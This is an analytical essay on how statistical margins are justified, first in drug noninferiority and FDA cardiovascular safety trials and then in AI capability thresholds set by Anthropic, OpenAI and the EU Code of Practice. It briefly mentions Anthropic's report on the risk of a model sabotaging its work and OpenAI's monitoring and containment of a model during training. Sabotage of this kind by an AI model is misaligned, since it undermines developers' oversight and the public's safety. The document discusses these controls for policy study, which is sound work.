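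Garattini and Bertelé have a strong case against trials of drugs that offer nothing new, but not against the noninferiority design itself. Their criticism also supports the European Medicines Agency's draft rule that a company should demonstrate a drug's other advantages instead of assuming them. Mahon and colleagues go further, doubting that a preserved fraction is suitable at all for deciding what a health service should pay for, because any loss of effectiveness affects patients and therefore the treatment's value for money.

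### A margin of 15 points in cystic fibrosis

In a trial of liprotamase, the result depended on the exact margin chosen. Most people with cystic fibrosis take pig enzymes with every meal because their pancreas does not supply enough enzymes to digest fat properly. Liprotamase is a manufactured alternative that would not depend on the supply of pig pancreases. The investigators randomised 129 patients to liprotamase or a pig enzyme and measured the percentage of dietary fat they absorbed. The noninferiority margin was 15 percentage points. After eight weeks the confidence interval extended to a loss of 16 points, so the trial did not show that liprotamase was noninferior.

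*Study Design Considerations for the Evaluation of Pancreatic Enzyme Replacement Therapy* (Konstan, Ramsey and colleagues, 2026) has since shown how to derive such a margin. Konstan was also the first author of the liprotamase trial report. In the paper's pooled analysis of five placebo-controlled trials, enzyme products raised fat absorption by 33 points (95% confidence interval 28 to 38). M1 is therefore 28, and preserving half of it gives a margin of 14.

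By this standard, the original margin was slightly too generous, since a loss of 15 points leaves only 46% of M1. A defender could reply that the same loss leaves 55% of the best estimate of the effect, 33 points. Liprotamase missed both margins, so the choice between them doesn't change the verdict. It would have passed easily if regulators had required only an effect over placebo, because even with a loss of 16 points, it would raise fat absorption by at least 12 points more than placebo.

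The past effect may not apply exactly to the new trial. The placebo-controlled trials that led to approval of the pig enzymes were short, while patients in the new trial took their enzymes for eight weeks. The new trial also admitted only patients who absorbed more than 80% of fat on a pig enzyme, so the control may have worked better in them than in patients generally. If so, the margin would be safer as a test of whether liprotamase works.

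The clinical objection is more serious. A patient who absorbed 85% of fat on the old enzyme could fall to 70% on a drug that barely met the margin. Some trials have taken fat absorption below 80% without enzymes as a sign that a patient needs treatment. Konstan and colleagues say that preserving 50% of the control's effect is only a starting point and that a very effective control may call for a stricter margin.

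A stricter margin would be feasible. By one calculation, a trial with a margin of 15 points needs at least 31 patients per group, if the drugs are equal and fat absorption has a standard deviation of 15 points. By the same reasoning, a margin of 7 points, which preserves three quarters of M1, needs about 140 per group, or 280 in total. The liprotamase trial enrolled fewer than half that many, but nearly 40,000 people in the United States have the disease.

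## What justifies a margin for harm

Unlike the liprotamase margin, a risk margin (the largest increase in a harm that a safety trial must exclude) has no M1 to limit it. Suppose people with diabetes have 20 heart attacks and strokes per thousand each year. Past trials can establish that rate, but they cannot show that 26 would be acceptable and 36 would not. Whoever sets the margin has to decide how much added risk to accept.

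The FDA's 2016 guidance excludes safety trials. The European Medicines Agency's 2025 draft covers them but does not explain how to work out "an acceptable increase in risk". It is more definite about the comparator, which should usually be the best available treatment. The choice of comparator matters because the margin limits harm only relative to the comparator. If the comparator itself raises the risk of a heart attack by 30%, a new drug with a risk 30% higher than the comparator's would leave patients with 69% more risk than no treatment.

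### The FDA's two limits for diabetes drugs

The best-known margins for harm come from the FDA's *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008), a guidance document issued after an analysis linked the diabetes drug rosiglitazone to heart attacks. Companies had been winning approval for type 2 diabetes drugs by showing that they lowered blood sugar. The FDA continued to accept this as evidence of benefit, but it also wanted companies to count the heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths in their trials and compare the risk between the new drug and control groups. The FDA's next step depended on the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio.

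| Upper bound of the risk ratio | What the FDA recommended |
|---|---|
| 1.8 or more | Run a large safety trial before applying for approval |
| Between 1.3 and 1.8 | Apply, but generally expect to run another trial after approval to exclude 1.3 |
| Below 1.3 | Apply; a further cardiovascular trial may not be necessary |

The FDA did not treat an upper bound below 1.8 as sufficient, and warned that an estimated ratio of 1.5 "would not be reassuring" even then. A trial would need at least about 460 events to produce such a result, and the lower bound would then be about 1.25, so the company would have met the limit while showing that its drug was harmful.

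Because data are limited at approval, the FDA would allow a risk ratio of up to 1.8 to remain possible if the best estimate was much lower. It was not willing to accept an actual 80% increase in heart attacks. A drug that passes an efficacy margin also usually falls short of the control by much less than the margin, but the difference between what remains possible and what is accepted matters more when the outcome is heart attacks.

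### How many events each limit requires

The precision of a hazard ratio depends mainly on the number of events, not the number of patients. If a trial has two groups of equal size and a total of d events, split about evenly, the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is roughly

√(1/(d/2) + 1/(d/2)) = 2/√d

As in an efficacy trial, a drug that makes no difference has a 90% chance of passing if the margin is 1.96 + 1.28 standard errors from no difference. On the logarithmic scale that distance is ln M, where M is the margin, which gives

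d = 4(z<sub>α</sub> + z<sub>β</sub>)² / (ln M)²

Here z<sub>α</sub> is 1.96, for the usual 2.5% risk of error, and z<sub>β</sub> is 1.28, for the 90% chance of passing. The table applies the formula to the FDA's two limits and to two others for comparison. The last column assumes 2 events per 100 patient-years, where a patient-year is one patient followed for one year.

| Margin | Events needed | Largest estimate that still passes | Patients needed, followed for two years |
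|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1,265 | 1.07 | 31,600 |
| 1.3 | 611 | 1.11 | 15,300 |
| 1.4 | 372 | 1.14 | 9,300 |
| 1.8 | 122 | 1.26 | 3,050 |

Real trials were close to these sizes. SUSTAIN-6, a preapproval trial of semaglutide, was designed to exclude 1.8. According to an FDA background paper (2018), its investigators planned for at least 122 events and enrolled 3,297 patients, who stayed in the trial for a median of 2.1 years. A trial of another drug, saxagliptin, was about the size needed to exclude 1.3. It enrolled 16,492 patients, who stayed for the same median time.

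These numbers assume the drug has no effect on cardiovascular risk. If it lowers the risk by 10%, 311 events are enough to exclude 1.3, but if it raises the risk by 10%, the trial needs 1,507. A company that suspects a small increase therefore needs a much larger trial to show that the increase is within the limit.

The next table shows how well the two tests separate safe drugs from harmful ones.

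| True hazard ratio | Passes at 1.8 with 122 events | Passes at 1.3 with 611 events |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 90% | 90% |
| 1.1 | 78% | 54% |
| 1.2 | 61% | 17% |
| 1.3 | 44% | 2.5% |
| 1.5 | 17% | Under 0.1% |
| 1.8 | 2.5% | Under 0.1% |

The first test is good at stopping drugs that nearly double the risk, but a drug that raises it by 30% has almost an even chance of passing. The second test would probably catch that drug, but by then doctors would be prescribing it. Suppose the second result comes four years after approval and 100,000 people take the drug throughout that time. If patients on other treatment have 20 heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths per 1,000 patient-years, the drug would cause about 2,400 more.

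The number of events also doesn't determine how long each patient takes the drug. A company could collect 122 events from 3,050 patients in two years or from 12,200 patients in six months, and the formula treats the two trials alike, even though the shorter one could miss a harm that takes a year to develop. This is presumably why the FDA separately suggested that trials last at least two years, instead of the usual three to six months.

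### Why 1.8 and 1.3?

The FDA did not explain either number in its guidance. Mary Parks, who directed the FDA division responsible for diabetes drugs, said when the guidance came out that the agency needed to understand the drugs' safety better, according to Pharmaceutical Online's *FDA Announces New Recommendations On Evaluating Cardiovascular Risk In Drugs* (2008). That is a reason to have a limit, but it doesn't explain the FDA's choice of numbers, because any limit between 1.1 and 3 would have improved its understanding.

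The lower limit has some support from the FDA's advisers. The FDA later recalled that most members of a July 2008 committee of outside experts had considered an upper bound of 1.2 to 1.4 reasonable. It chose 1.3, the middle of that range. Expert opinion is a legitimate basis for a clinical judgement, but this range left the FDA a good deal of choice. A trial needs more than three times as many events to rule out 1.2 as to rule out 1.4, and with 20 events per 1,000 patient-years, a bound of 1.2 allows 4 extra events instead of 8.

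The higher limit is well outside the range most advisers thought reasonable, and it seems to have come from a dispute about timing. Goldfine, a committee member, explains in *Assessing the Cardiovascular Safety of Diabetes Therapies* (2008) that the FDA had asked when in the approval process it should obtain cardiovascular data. According to a Junkfood Science blog post about the meeting, *FDA reviews diabetes drug approval process* (2008), members could not agree on how many events a company should need to rule out a large hazard before approval. One adviser expected higher costs and a delay of perhaps six months, while another, the paediatrician Eric Felner, feared unacceptable delays.

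BioCentury's *Diabetes safety test* (2008) called the result a "middle path" between safety advocates, who wanted cardiovascular outcome trials before approval, and their opponents. Excluding 1.8 takes a fifth as many events as excluding 1.3, so a company could do it before approval and run the larger trial afterwards. Pink Sheet's *FDA Diabetes Guidance Encourages Enrollment Of Sicker Patients* reported that the FDA also said development would not necessarily take longer if companies used a robust protocol.

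This means the 1.8 margin rests largely on feasibility. The European Medicines Agency objects to choosing an efficacy margin to suit an affordable trial, and that objection seems to apply equally to margins for harm.

A better defence of the two-stage rule is that delay also harms patients. If companies had to collect 611 events before approval, patients would wait longer for drugs they needed, most of which might turn out to be harmless. A wide limit for a few years could then do more good than harm. But to make this argument properly, the FDA would have had to estimate how many patients would benefit from earlier access, how likely a new drug was to be harmful, and how many people would take it before the second trial ended. A drug for a disease with few other treatments would justify a wider first limit than the tenth drug of its kind.

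The cost of a trial also depends on which patients a company enrols. Before 2008, companies mostly tested diabetes drugs in people with little heart disease. In the main trials of saxagliptin, only 3% to 13% of patients had a history of coronary artery disease, and the liraglutide trials excluded people with significant cardiovascular disease. In SUSTAIN-6, a later trial, 83% of patients had clinical evidence of cardiovascular disease. The Duke Clinical Research Institute (DCRI, 2020) notes that recruiting such patients helped later trials to collect enough events. To collect 122 events, a company needs 24,400 patient-years if patients have 5 events per 1,000 patient-years, but 3,050 if they have 40.

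### Relative and absolute limits

As with efficacy margins, the number of extra events that a ratio allows depends on how many patients would have had anyway.

| Events per 1,000 patient-years on control | Extra events allowed by 1.3 | Extra events allowed by 1.8 | Patient-years needed to exclude 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5 | 4 | 122,200 |
| 20 | 6 | 16 | 30,600 |
| 40 | 12 | 32 | 15,300 |

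In the middle row, where the baseline rate is 2 events per 100 patient-years, a drug at the limit of 1.3 causes 6 extra events per 1,000 patient-years, or one for every 167 people who take it for a year. A million users would have 6,000 extra events a year. The ratio also allows the most extra harm in the sickest patients, in whom trials are easiest to run.

Enrolling sick patients still makes sense if the drug multiplies everyone's risk by the same factor, because the ratio measured in them then applies to healthier patients too. The FDA also argued that patients with advanced disease would probably take the drug once it was approved, so companies should study its safety in them. But suppose the drug adds 4 events per 1,000 patient-years in everyone, perhaps because it causes clots in people whose arteries are otherwise healthy. The ratio is then 1.1 in patients who have 40 events per 1,000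 patient-years on the control, which gives the drug a reasonable chance of meeting the stricter limit, but 1.8 in patients who have only 5.

A regulator could instead set the limit as a difference, such as 6 extra events per 1,000 patient-years. This is closer to what patients care about, but it can be too easy to meet. If the control group has 5 events per 1,000 patient-years, a drug that doubles the risk adds only 5 and stays within the limit. The same drug might add 40 in sicker patients, and the regulator would have little warning of this from the trial.

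Whether the limit is an absolute difference or a ratio also affects which patients a company has reason to recruit. To exclude 6 extra events per 1,000 patient-years with the usual error rates, a trial needs about 23,000 patient-years if both treatment groups have 20 events per 1,000, but fewer than 6,000 if both have 5. A company can therefore save money by enrolling healthier patients when the limit is absolute, or sicker ones when it is a ratio.

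Event rates can also differ from those planned. *Assessment of Noninferiority Margins in Cardiovascular Medicine Trials* recalculated trials' margins from the event rates that occurred, which changed the conclusion in one of every four trials. In most of these, the investigators had not warned readers to interpret the result cautiously. The article suggests that using both an absolute and a relative margin might be safest.

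For harm, it works well to limit both the ratio and the difference in event rates. Suppose a trial must rule out both a ratio of 1.3 and a difference of 6 events per 1,000 patient-years. If patients on the control have 40 events per 1,000 patient-years, the absolute limit is stricter, equivalent to a ratio of 1.15. If they have 5, the ratio is stricter and allows only 1.5 extra events. With both limits, a company could not make the test more lenient by choosing unusually healthy or unusually sick patients. The drawback is that at either extreme the trial has to be larger than it would be with the easier limit alone.

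### Which harms count

The choice of outcome can matter more than the size of the margin. The FDA's limits applied to a combined count that had to include cardiovascular deaths, heart attacks and strokes, and could include other events, such as hospital stays for unstable heart disease. A drug could meet both limits and still cause a harm that was not in the count.

Something similar had already happened in ACCORD, a trial that compared intensive lowering of blood sugar with standard treatment. The hazard ratio for the combined outcome of heart attack, stroke or cardiovascular death was 0.90 (95% confidence interval 0.78 to 1.04). A drug with this result would easily have met the limit of 1.3. But 257 patients died from any cause in the intensive group and 203 in the standard group, a hazard ratio of 1.22 (95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.46). If the limit had applied to deaths, intensive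 treatment would have missed it, and the FDA would presumably not have found the estimate reassuring.

Heart failure was another gap. *Evaluating the cardiovascular safety of new medications for type 2 diabetes* reviews the first five trials completed under the guidance. It reports that all five excluded the level of risk the FDA considered unacceptable, but that in one of them, patients on the new drug were more often admitted to hospital with heart failure.

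Adding more outcomes to the count only partly solves the problem, because the combined ratio can hide an increase in one of them. If a drug doubles the rate of one event that makes up a tenth of the total and leaves the rest unchanged, the combined ratio is only 1.1. Setting a separate limit for each outcome would detect this more reliably, but requires enough events of each kind. If heart failure made up a tenth of all events, a trial would need about ten times as many patients to exclude a ratio of 1.3 for heart failure alone as for all events combined. For rarer harms, regulators usually have to judge from smaller numbers instead of using a formal test.

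### What patients get in return

Neither expert opinion nor feasibility explains why any extra heart attacks should be acceptable. The most convincing reason would be that the drug prevents something worse or more common. Let B be the number of serious complications that the drug prevents per 1,000 patient-years, and let w be the number of those complications that patients consider as bad as one heart attack or stroke. The drug then does more good than harm if it causes fewer than B/w extra events. If R is the event rate on the control, the corresponding limit on the risk ratio is

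M = 1 + (B/w)/R

Suppose a diabetes drug prevents 12 cases of serious eye or kidney damage per 1,000 patient-years, and patients consider one heart attack as bad as three of these cases. The drug could then cause up to 4 extra heart attacks per 1,000 patient-years before its harm outweighed this benefit. If patients on the control have 10, 20 or 40 heart attacks per 1,000 patient-years, M is 1.4, 1.2 or 1.1 respectively. A trial would need more than 4,600 heart attacks to exclude a ratio of 1.1. A single ratio therefore cannot reflect the same balance of benefit and harm for all patients.

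The calculation relies on two numbers that the FDA did not have, B and w. The FDA approved diabetes drugs because they lowered HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, and it reasonably expected lower blood sugar to reduce damage to small blood vessels over many years. Trials lasting a few months could not measure that reduction, so B was uncertain when the FDA had to decide. w depends on patients' preferences, and the FDA's guidance contains no estimate of it. The FDA also had to set M below the break-even figure, because a drug that did as much harm as good would have no net benefit.

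The formula still implies that anyone who defends a margin of 1.3 for patients with 20 events per 1,000 patient-years must think the drug's other benefits could justify as many as 6 extra events over the same period, or at least a small chance of that many. That margin is difficult to defend for a drug that lowers blood sugar slightly, but it might be too strict for one that prevents most cases of blindness.

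B should count only what the new drug prevents beyond what an existing one would prevent. If a safe drug already lowers blood sugar just as well, B is close to zero and so is the acceptable harm. The FDA used a version of this reasoning to decide which drugs the limits should cover. It left out insulin for type 1 diabetes because patients need it immediately to stay alive, and because it thought long-term cardiovascular studies might be impractical there. Patients with type 2 diabetes can usually try several other drugs before insulin, so the FDA saw an opportunity to ask for more evidence.

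The acceptable harm should therefore shrink as better treatments appear. Some diabetes drugs tested under the guidance later proved to reduce cardiovascular risk. If an existing drug lowers the risk by 15%, a new drug with a ratio of 1.3 against placebo has a ratio of 1.53 against the existing drug. A limit that was reasonable in 2008 could be too lenient ten years later, even if patients' underlying risk stayed the same.

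The main weakness of precedent as a justification for a margin is that repeated use adds nothing to the original argument for it. According to DCRI, the trials typically used a margin of 1.3. The argument for that number was mainly that most members of one committee thought a number near it was reasonable. A common margin still has advantages, since companies cannot pick one to suit their own drug and doctors can compare results more easily.

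### Should every new drug have to meet the limit?

Critics objected more to the cost of meeting the 1.3 margin than to the number itself. In *Cardiovascular Outcomes Trials in Type 2 Diabetes*, Cefalu, Kaul and colleagues (2017) noted that the guidance had expanded both the scope and the cost of the research needed for approval. By then, companies had reported nine of these trials and terminated four, and another 13 were under way. The FDA approved 13 new non-insulin drugs for type 2 diabetes between the guidance and October 2018, despite early warnings, recalled in the Pink Sheet's *Tearing Down The Goalposts (Part 3)* (2018), that the rules would end the development of diabetes drugs. Nobody can say how many other drugs companies abandoned because of the expense.

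A more specific objection was that the FDA applied the limits to every new drug, even those with no sign of harm. *Evaluating the cardiovascular safety of new medications for type 2 diabetes* called for a more targeted approach because the first five trials, which covered three drug classes, had found no increase in heart attacks and similar events.

Five reassuring trials are weaker evidence than they seem. If a quarter of all new diabetes drugs were harmful, and trials always detected the harm, there would still be a 24% chance that five new drugs would all be harmless. The FDA had eight such results by 2018, which would have a 10% chance under the same assumptions. Drugs from the same class may also share the same risks, in which case regulators can infer less from the eight trials about a drug from a new class.

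The objection is stronger when there is little reason to suspect new drugs of harm. Suppose that 10% of new drugs raise cardiovascular risk by 50%, the rest are harmless, and each company runs a trial with 122 events to rule out a risk ratio of 1.8. Out of 1,000 drugs, 83 harmful ones fail, but so do about 90 harmless ones. If only 1% of new drugs are harmful, 8 harmful drugs fail along with about 99 harmless ones. A company whose harmless drug fails can collect more events and try again, so the mistake more often wastes time and money than deprives patients of a treatment. But when few drugs are harmful, most of that expense does not improve safety.

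Waiting for a sign of harm can fail because small trials in healthy people may not produce one. In the trials of muraglitazar, a diabetes drug that caused concern before the 2008 guidance, 35 of 2,374 patients on the drug died or had a heart attack or stroke, compared with 9 of 1,351 on placebo or another diabetes drug. The estimated relative risk was 2.23, but the confidence interval, 1.07 to 4.66, barely excluded no effect. A 30% increase in risk would probably not have shown up clearly in trials of that size.

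In October 2018, the FDA's advisers voted 10–9 in favour of continuing to exclude an unacceptable increase in cardiovascular risk for all new diabetes drugs, including those with no sign of harm (AJMC, *After FDA panel vote some see next generation of cardiovascular safety trials*). But Pink Sheet (2018) described the same committee as "essentially unanimous" that the FDA should drop the two numerical "goalposts". The agency later withdrew the 2008 guidance.

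Excluding an unacceptable risk is difficult without a number. A trial that ends with 300 events and an estimated ratio of exactly 1 has an upper confidence bound of 1.25. Regulators who accept that result accept a possible increase in risk of almost 25%, whether or not they set a margin beforehand. Without a stated margin, they can adjust the acceptable risk to a drug's benefits and to the patients who will take it, which a fixed ratio of 1.3 doesn't allow. But the company then plans its trial without knowing how much evidence will be enough, and regulators decide what is acceptable after seeing the results.

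## Numeric limits in AI capability thresholds

The FDA's limits of 1.8 and 1.3 determined what a company had to do next. A capability threshold does the same for an AI system. It is a level of dangerous ability at which the developer or a regulator requires added safeguards. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for such abilities, counts twelve companies with published safety policies. All the policies METR first studied in 2024 used capability thresholds.

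Two of these companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, define their thresholds mainly by describing what a model can do. Anthropic's numbers appear mostly in the tests it has used to judge whether a model has reached a threshold.

### What a threshold triggers

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the current version, took effect on 8 July. It has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which correspond to the levels Anthropic calls CB-1 and CB-2.

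A model reaches the CB-1 threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage, and to use it. Anthropic applies ASL-3 protections to such a model. These include software that screens for dangerous requests, access controls, rewards for people who find ways around the safeguards, and security against theft of the model. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy, archived as ETO's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, explains that such a model could greatly increase the number of people able to cause this damage, with no clear reason to expect defences to improve as much.

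CB-2 covers new weapons whose consequences would be at least comparable to those of COVID-19. A model reaches this threshold if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic then extends protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses of the model and tells policymakers about the most worrying routes to such a weapon.

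The footnotes to the CB-2 definition give rough numbers for the attackers' funding, which might be "millions of dollars", and for the scarce specialists, who might number in the hundreds. But neither threshold specifies how much more likely an attack must become. Anthropic says it cannot yet give highly specific detail in advance about which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

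When a threshold has no number, an estimate or confidence bound cannot be compared with it, so the treatment of doubtful cases matters more. From October 2024, Anthropic had to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from a threshold, which put the burden of proof on the company. It now commits to discussing in regular Risk Reports whether it believes it has crossed a threshold, but this commitment does not specify what it will do when it is unsure.

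### Anthropic's cut-offs for uplift trials

A human uplift trial measures how much better people do at a task with an AI system than without it. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025) compared seven developers and listed such a trial only for Anthropic. Anthropic reported the trial in its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which describes the models' safety tests.

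Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the others could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Uplift is the Claude users' average score divided by the control group's.

Anthropic's threat analysis indicated that an uplift of 5 or more would create significant additional risk, and that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable. The control group scored 25% ± 13%. People using Opus 4 scored 63% ± 13%, an uplift of 2.53, and people using Sonnet 4 scored 42% ± 11%, an uplift of 1.70. Every participant made at least one critical error.

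Both results are below the 2.8 cut-off, but Anthropic treated the two models differently. It concluded that Sonnet 4 did not need ASL-3 protections. It considered Opus 4 too close to the cut-off to rule out needing them, and released it with those protections as a precaution. Other tests of Opus 4 also contributed to this decision.

Anthropic compared point estimates with the cut-offs, then judged how close was too close. A regulator following the logic of a noninferiority trial would ask whether the upper confidence bound was below 2.8. The answer depends on what the "±" figures mean, which Anthropic does not explain in its account of the trial. The table gives approximate 95% intervals for three possible meanings, assuming nine people per group.

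| Meaning of "±" | Opus 4 uplift, 95% interval | Sonnet 4 uplift, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of individual scores | 1.8 to 3.6 | 1.2 to 2.5 |
| Half the width of a 95% interval | 1.4 to 4.4 | 0.9 to 3.0 |
| Standard error of the average | 0.8 to 7.6 | 0.5 to 5.3 |

Opus 4 would fail on any of these readings, so Anthropic's caution was justified. Sonnet 4 would pass only on the first. Anthropic bore the burden of the uncertainty about Opus 4 by adding safeguards that it had not shown to be necessary. The uncertainty about Sonnet 4 put the public at risk, because Anthropic released the model with too little protection if its true uplift was above 2.8.

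A larger but still small trial could have reduced the uncertainty about Sonnet 4. On the first reading, if Sonnet 4's true uplift was 1.70, a trial with 15 people per group would have a 90% chance of excluding an uplift of 2.8. If Opus 4's true uplift was 2.53, a trial would need about 320 people per group to have the same chance.

Whether a model reaches a cut-off also depends on how well the control group does. If the control group had scored 22.5% instead of 25%, Opus 4's uplift would have been exactly 2.8, with no change in what the model could do. When the control group scores 25%, no model can reach an uplift of 5, because that would require a score of 125%. Anthropic offers an alternative upper limit, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, but does not define it there. If it means a score of 80%, a model would reach it at 3.2 times the control group's score.

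### Why 2.8 and 5?

The cut-offs come from an analysis of real attacks, in which people also need materials, persistence and practical skills that are hard to learn from text. Anthropic calls a written plan a much weaker proxy for a real attack, but says it used a similar cut-off to be conservative. That choice is cautious if Claude helps people more with writing a plan than with carrying it out, which seems likely. But Anthropic also says it is unsure how uplift in a test translates into real-world uplift, and that its best estimates depend on a probabilistic model.

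Anthropic gives its cut-offs without stating what probability of an attack or number of deaths it considered acceptable, so outsiders cannot check why an uplift of 2.8 is acceptable and 3.5 might not be. It may have a good reason, since it withholds some thresholds and results on these weapons as too sensitive to publish. Readers are still in much the same position as with the FDA's 1.8, which also came without a derivation.

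The system card contains several other numeric limits. Some of them use experts' performance as the standard, which at least has a clear meaning.

| Test | Limit | Result for Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Long virology tasks | Below 50% rules out the need for ASL-3; above 80% points to it | 83% on one task, 72% on the other |
| Virology questions with images | 22.1%, the experts' average | Above the limit, as was an earlier model |
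| Questions about biological weapons | At least as good as experts on more than 80% of 33 questions | Better than experts on 17 |
| Removing near-duplicates from a file | Success in 20% of attempts | Success in 15 of 46 attempts (33%) |
| AI research tasks | A score below 0.6 rules out the ability to do an entry-level researcher's job | 0.355 |

Anthropic again compares estimates, not confidence bounds, with these limits, but it chooses some of the estimates cautiously. The 83% for the first virology task is the best of five attempts. The average would have been lower, but an attacker could also try several times. For another set of biology questions, Anthropic preferred the average because an attacker could not tell which answers were right. Opus 4 averaged 0.45 on that set, but scored 0.81 when Anthropic took the best of 30 attempts at each question.

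In the duplicate-removal task, it can matter a lot whether the 20% limit applies to the estimated success rate or to its upper confidence bound. Sonnet 4 succeeded in 8 of 29 attempts, which put it over the limit. With 5 successes, or 17%, its estimate would have been below 20%, but the upper bound would have been well above it. The bound would have been below 20% only if Sonnet 4 had succeeded at most once. Developers have less excuse for small samples than researchers running human trials, because they can usually repeat an automated test many more times without recruiting anyone.

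These limits also went out of date quickly. Once an earlier Claude model beat the experts on the virology questions with images, Anthropic considered that test saturated, meaning it could no longer help distinguish safer models from more dangerous ones. Anthropic reached the same conclusion about the duplicate-removal task.

It is unclear whether Anthropic still applies the figures 2.8 and 5 to its uplift trials. Version 3.4 of its policy contains neither number. According to *Section 2*, a third-party summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), Anthropic now puts less emphasis on cut-offs that rule a capability in or out, and more on an overall assessment of risk. It concluded that Mythos Preview had probably crossed the CB-1 threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 begins its summary of these evaluations by comparing the model with Claude Fable 5, which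 was already available.

### Twice the usual rate of progress

Anthropic does use a number in its threshold for the automation of AI research. A model reaches the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably relate to automation. Anthropic fears that dangerous abilities of every kind could develop very quickly if AI systems did most of this research.

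Acceleration counts as dramatic if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the rate it would otherwise expect, and also at twice the fastest rate it observed over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to the research. Automation must plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues.

Anthropic illustrates a doubling in the rate of progress with "effective" computing power, which counts both additional computing and more efficient algorithms. If each improves threefold in a normal year, effective computing power grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. At twice the rate, it grows by two normal years' worth in one year, a factor of 9 × 9 = 81. A factor of 18 would be only about 1.3 times the usual rate, since 9<sup>1.3</sup> is about 18.

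Anthropic has clarified the threshold twice. Its earlier wording could be read as a doubling of researchers' productivity, so Anthropic (2026) explained in April that the doubling referred to overall progress in AI capabilities. In July it addressed a case in which progress would have slowed without AI. Suppose the rate of progress would have halved without AI tools but stayed constant with them. The rate would be twice what it would otherwise have been, but Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed, because progress would be no faster than before.

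Anthropic tests for acceleration because the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors. It gives no reason for setting the limit at 2 instead of 1.5 or 3, and it admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

The test treats doubt about what caused a doubling in the rate of progress differently from doubt about the doubling itself. Automation need only be a plausible cause, so doubt about the cause counts against Anthropic. But Anthropic must observe or expect the doubling, which suggests that the test relies on a best estimate. If Anthropic estimated progress at 1.8 times the usual rate, with a range of 1.3 to 2.4, a literal reading would put that estimate below the threshold, and the public would bear the risk that the true figure was above 2.

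If a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development activities, analyse them for threats, and complete ambitious research projects on security. If it also had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have such a model, it would delay development and deployment as needed until it could make a strong case that catastrophic risk was contained. That commitment would lapse if Anthropic no longer believed it had a significant lead.

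An earlier threshold, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher, had become hard to apply even with numeric tests. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but said that being confident of this required more subjective assessments than it would like. Anthropic supplemented that judgement with a published report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work.

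### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company prepares for AI abilities that create new risks of severe harm. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that improve themselves. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the framework has two capability levels, High for models that could amplify existing routes to severe harm and Critical for models that could introduce routes that have never existed.

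The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that a model rated High must have safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and one rated Critical must have them even during development. An internal group reviews the safeguards and advises OpenAI's management, which makes the final decision. The required safeguards also vary by type of danger. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, a High rating in biology or chemistry requires security controls and, for models offered to the public, protection against misuse, while a High rating in self-improvement requires only security controls. The commentary adds that OpenAI had not yet specified its responses to Critical models or described its capability tests in detail.

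OpenAI may rely mainly on descriptions because amplifying an existing danger differs in kind from creating a new one. A number could still be useful for the High level, because almost any useful tool amplifies some existing danger a little. OpenAI has to decide how much amplification counts, and outsiders cannot easily check that decision.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It based this conclusion on several days of internal evaluations and on expert assessments. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI described the evidence as preliminary, but said that this evidence and a separate security incident had made stronger monitoring and containment during training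 more urgent.

"Cannot rule out" resembles the null hypothesis of a noninferiority trial, in which a drug counts as unacceptably bad until the data show otherwise. In August, uncertainty about Astra likewise counted against OpenAI, which responded before it was sure. But OpenAI did not compare a confidence bound with a numeric limit, so it had no fixed error rate, and it and its experts had to judge how much evidence would be enough.

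### The safety margin in the EU's Code of Practice

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* applies to the most advanced models. Developers who sign the Code must define measurable levels of risk, based mainly on what a model can do, and include at least one level that the model has not reached. They must also justify why their use of these levels keeps the risk acceptable.

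When developers decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must do so while "incorporating a safety margin" (Measure 4.1). The margin must be appropriate for the risk and allow for limitations, changes and uncertainties in three areas:

- **The source of the risk.** For example, the model may become more capable after the assessment.
- **The assessment.** Testers may fail to bring out everything the model can do, or similar assessments may have been inaccurate in the past.
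- **The safeguards.** Users may get around them or switch them off.

The Commission sets no number. Developers choose their own margins and give the details in a report to the EU's AI Office before they put the model on the market (Measure 7.2). The Commission also does not say whether to compare an estimate or a confidence bound with the limit. In principle the developer bears the uncertainty, because a model that is too close to the limit counts as unacceptable, but the developer also decides what counts as too close.

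METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for developers who want to follow the Code. The summary in the August version describes safety margins as "applied based on uncertainty levels", without a figure. METR did set a numeric threshold for one of the risk levels, which a model reaches if it succeeds half the time on hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. METR cautions that the template does not necessarily represent its view of an ideal framework.

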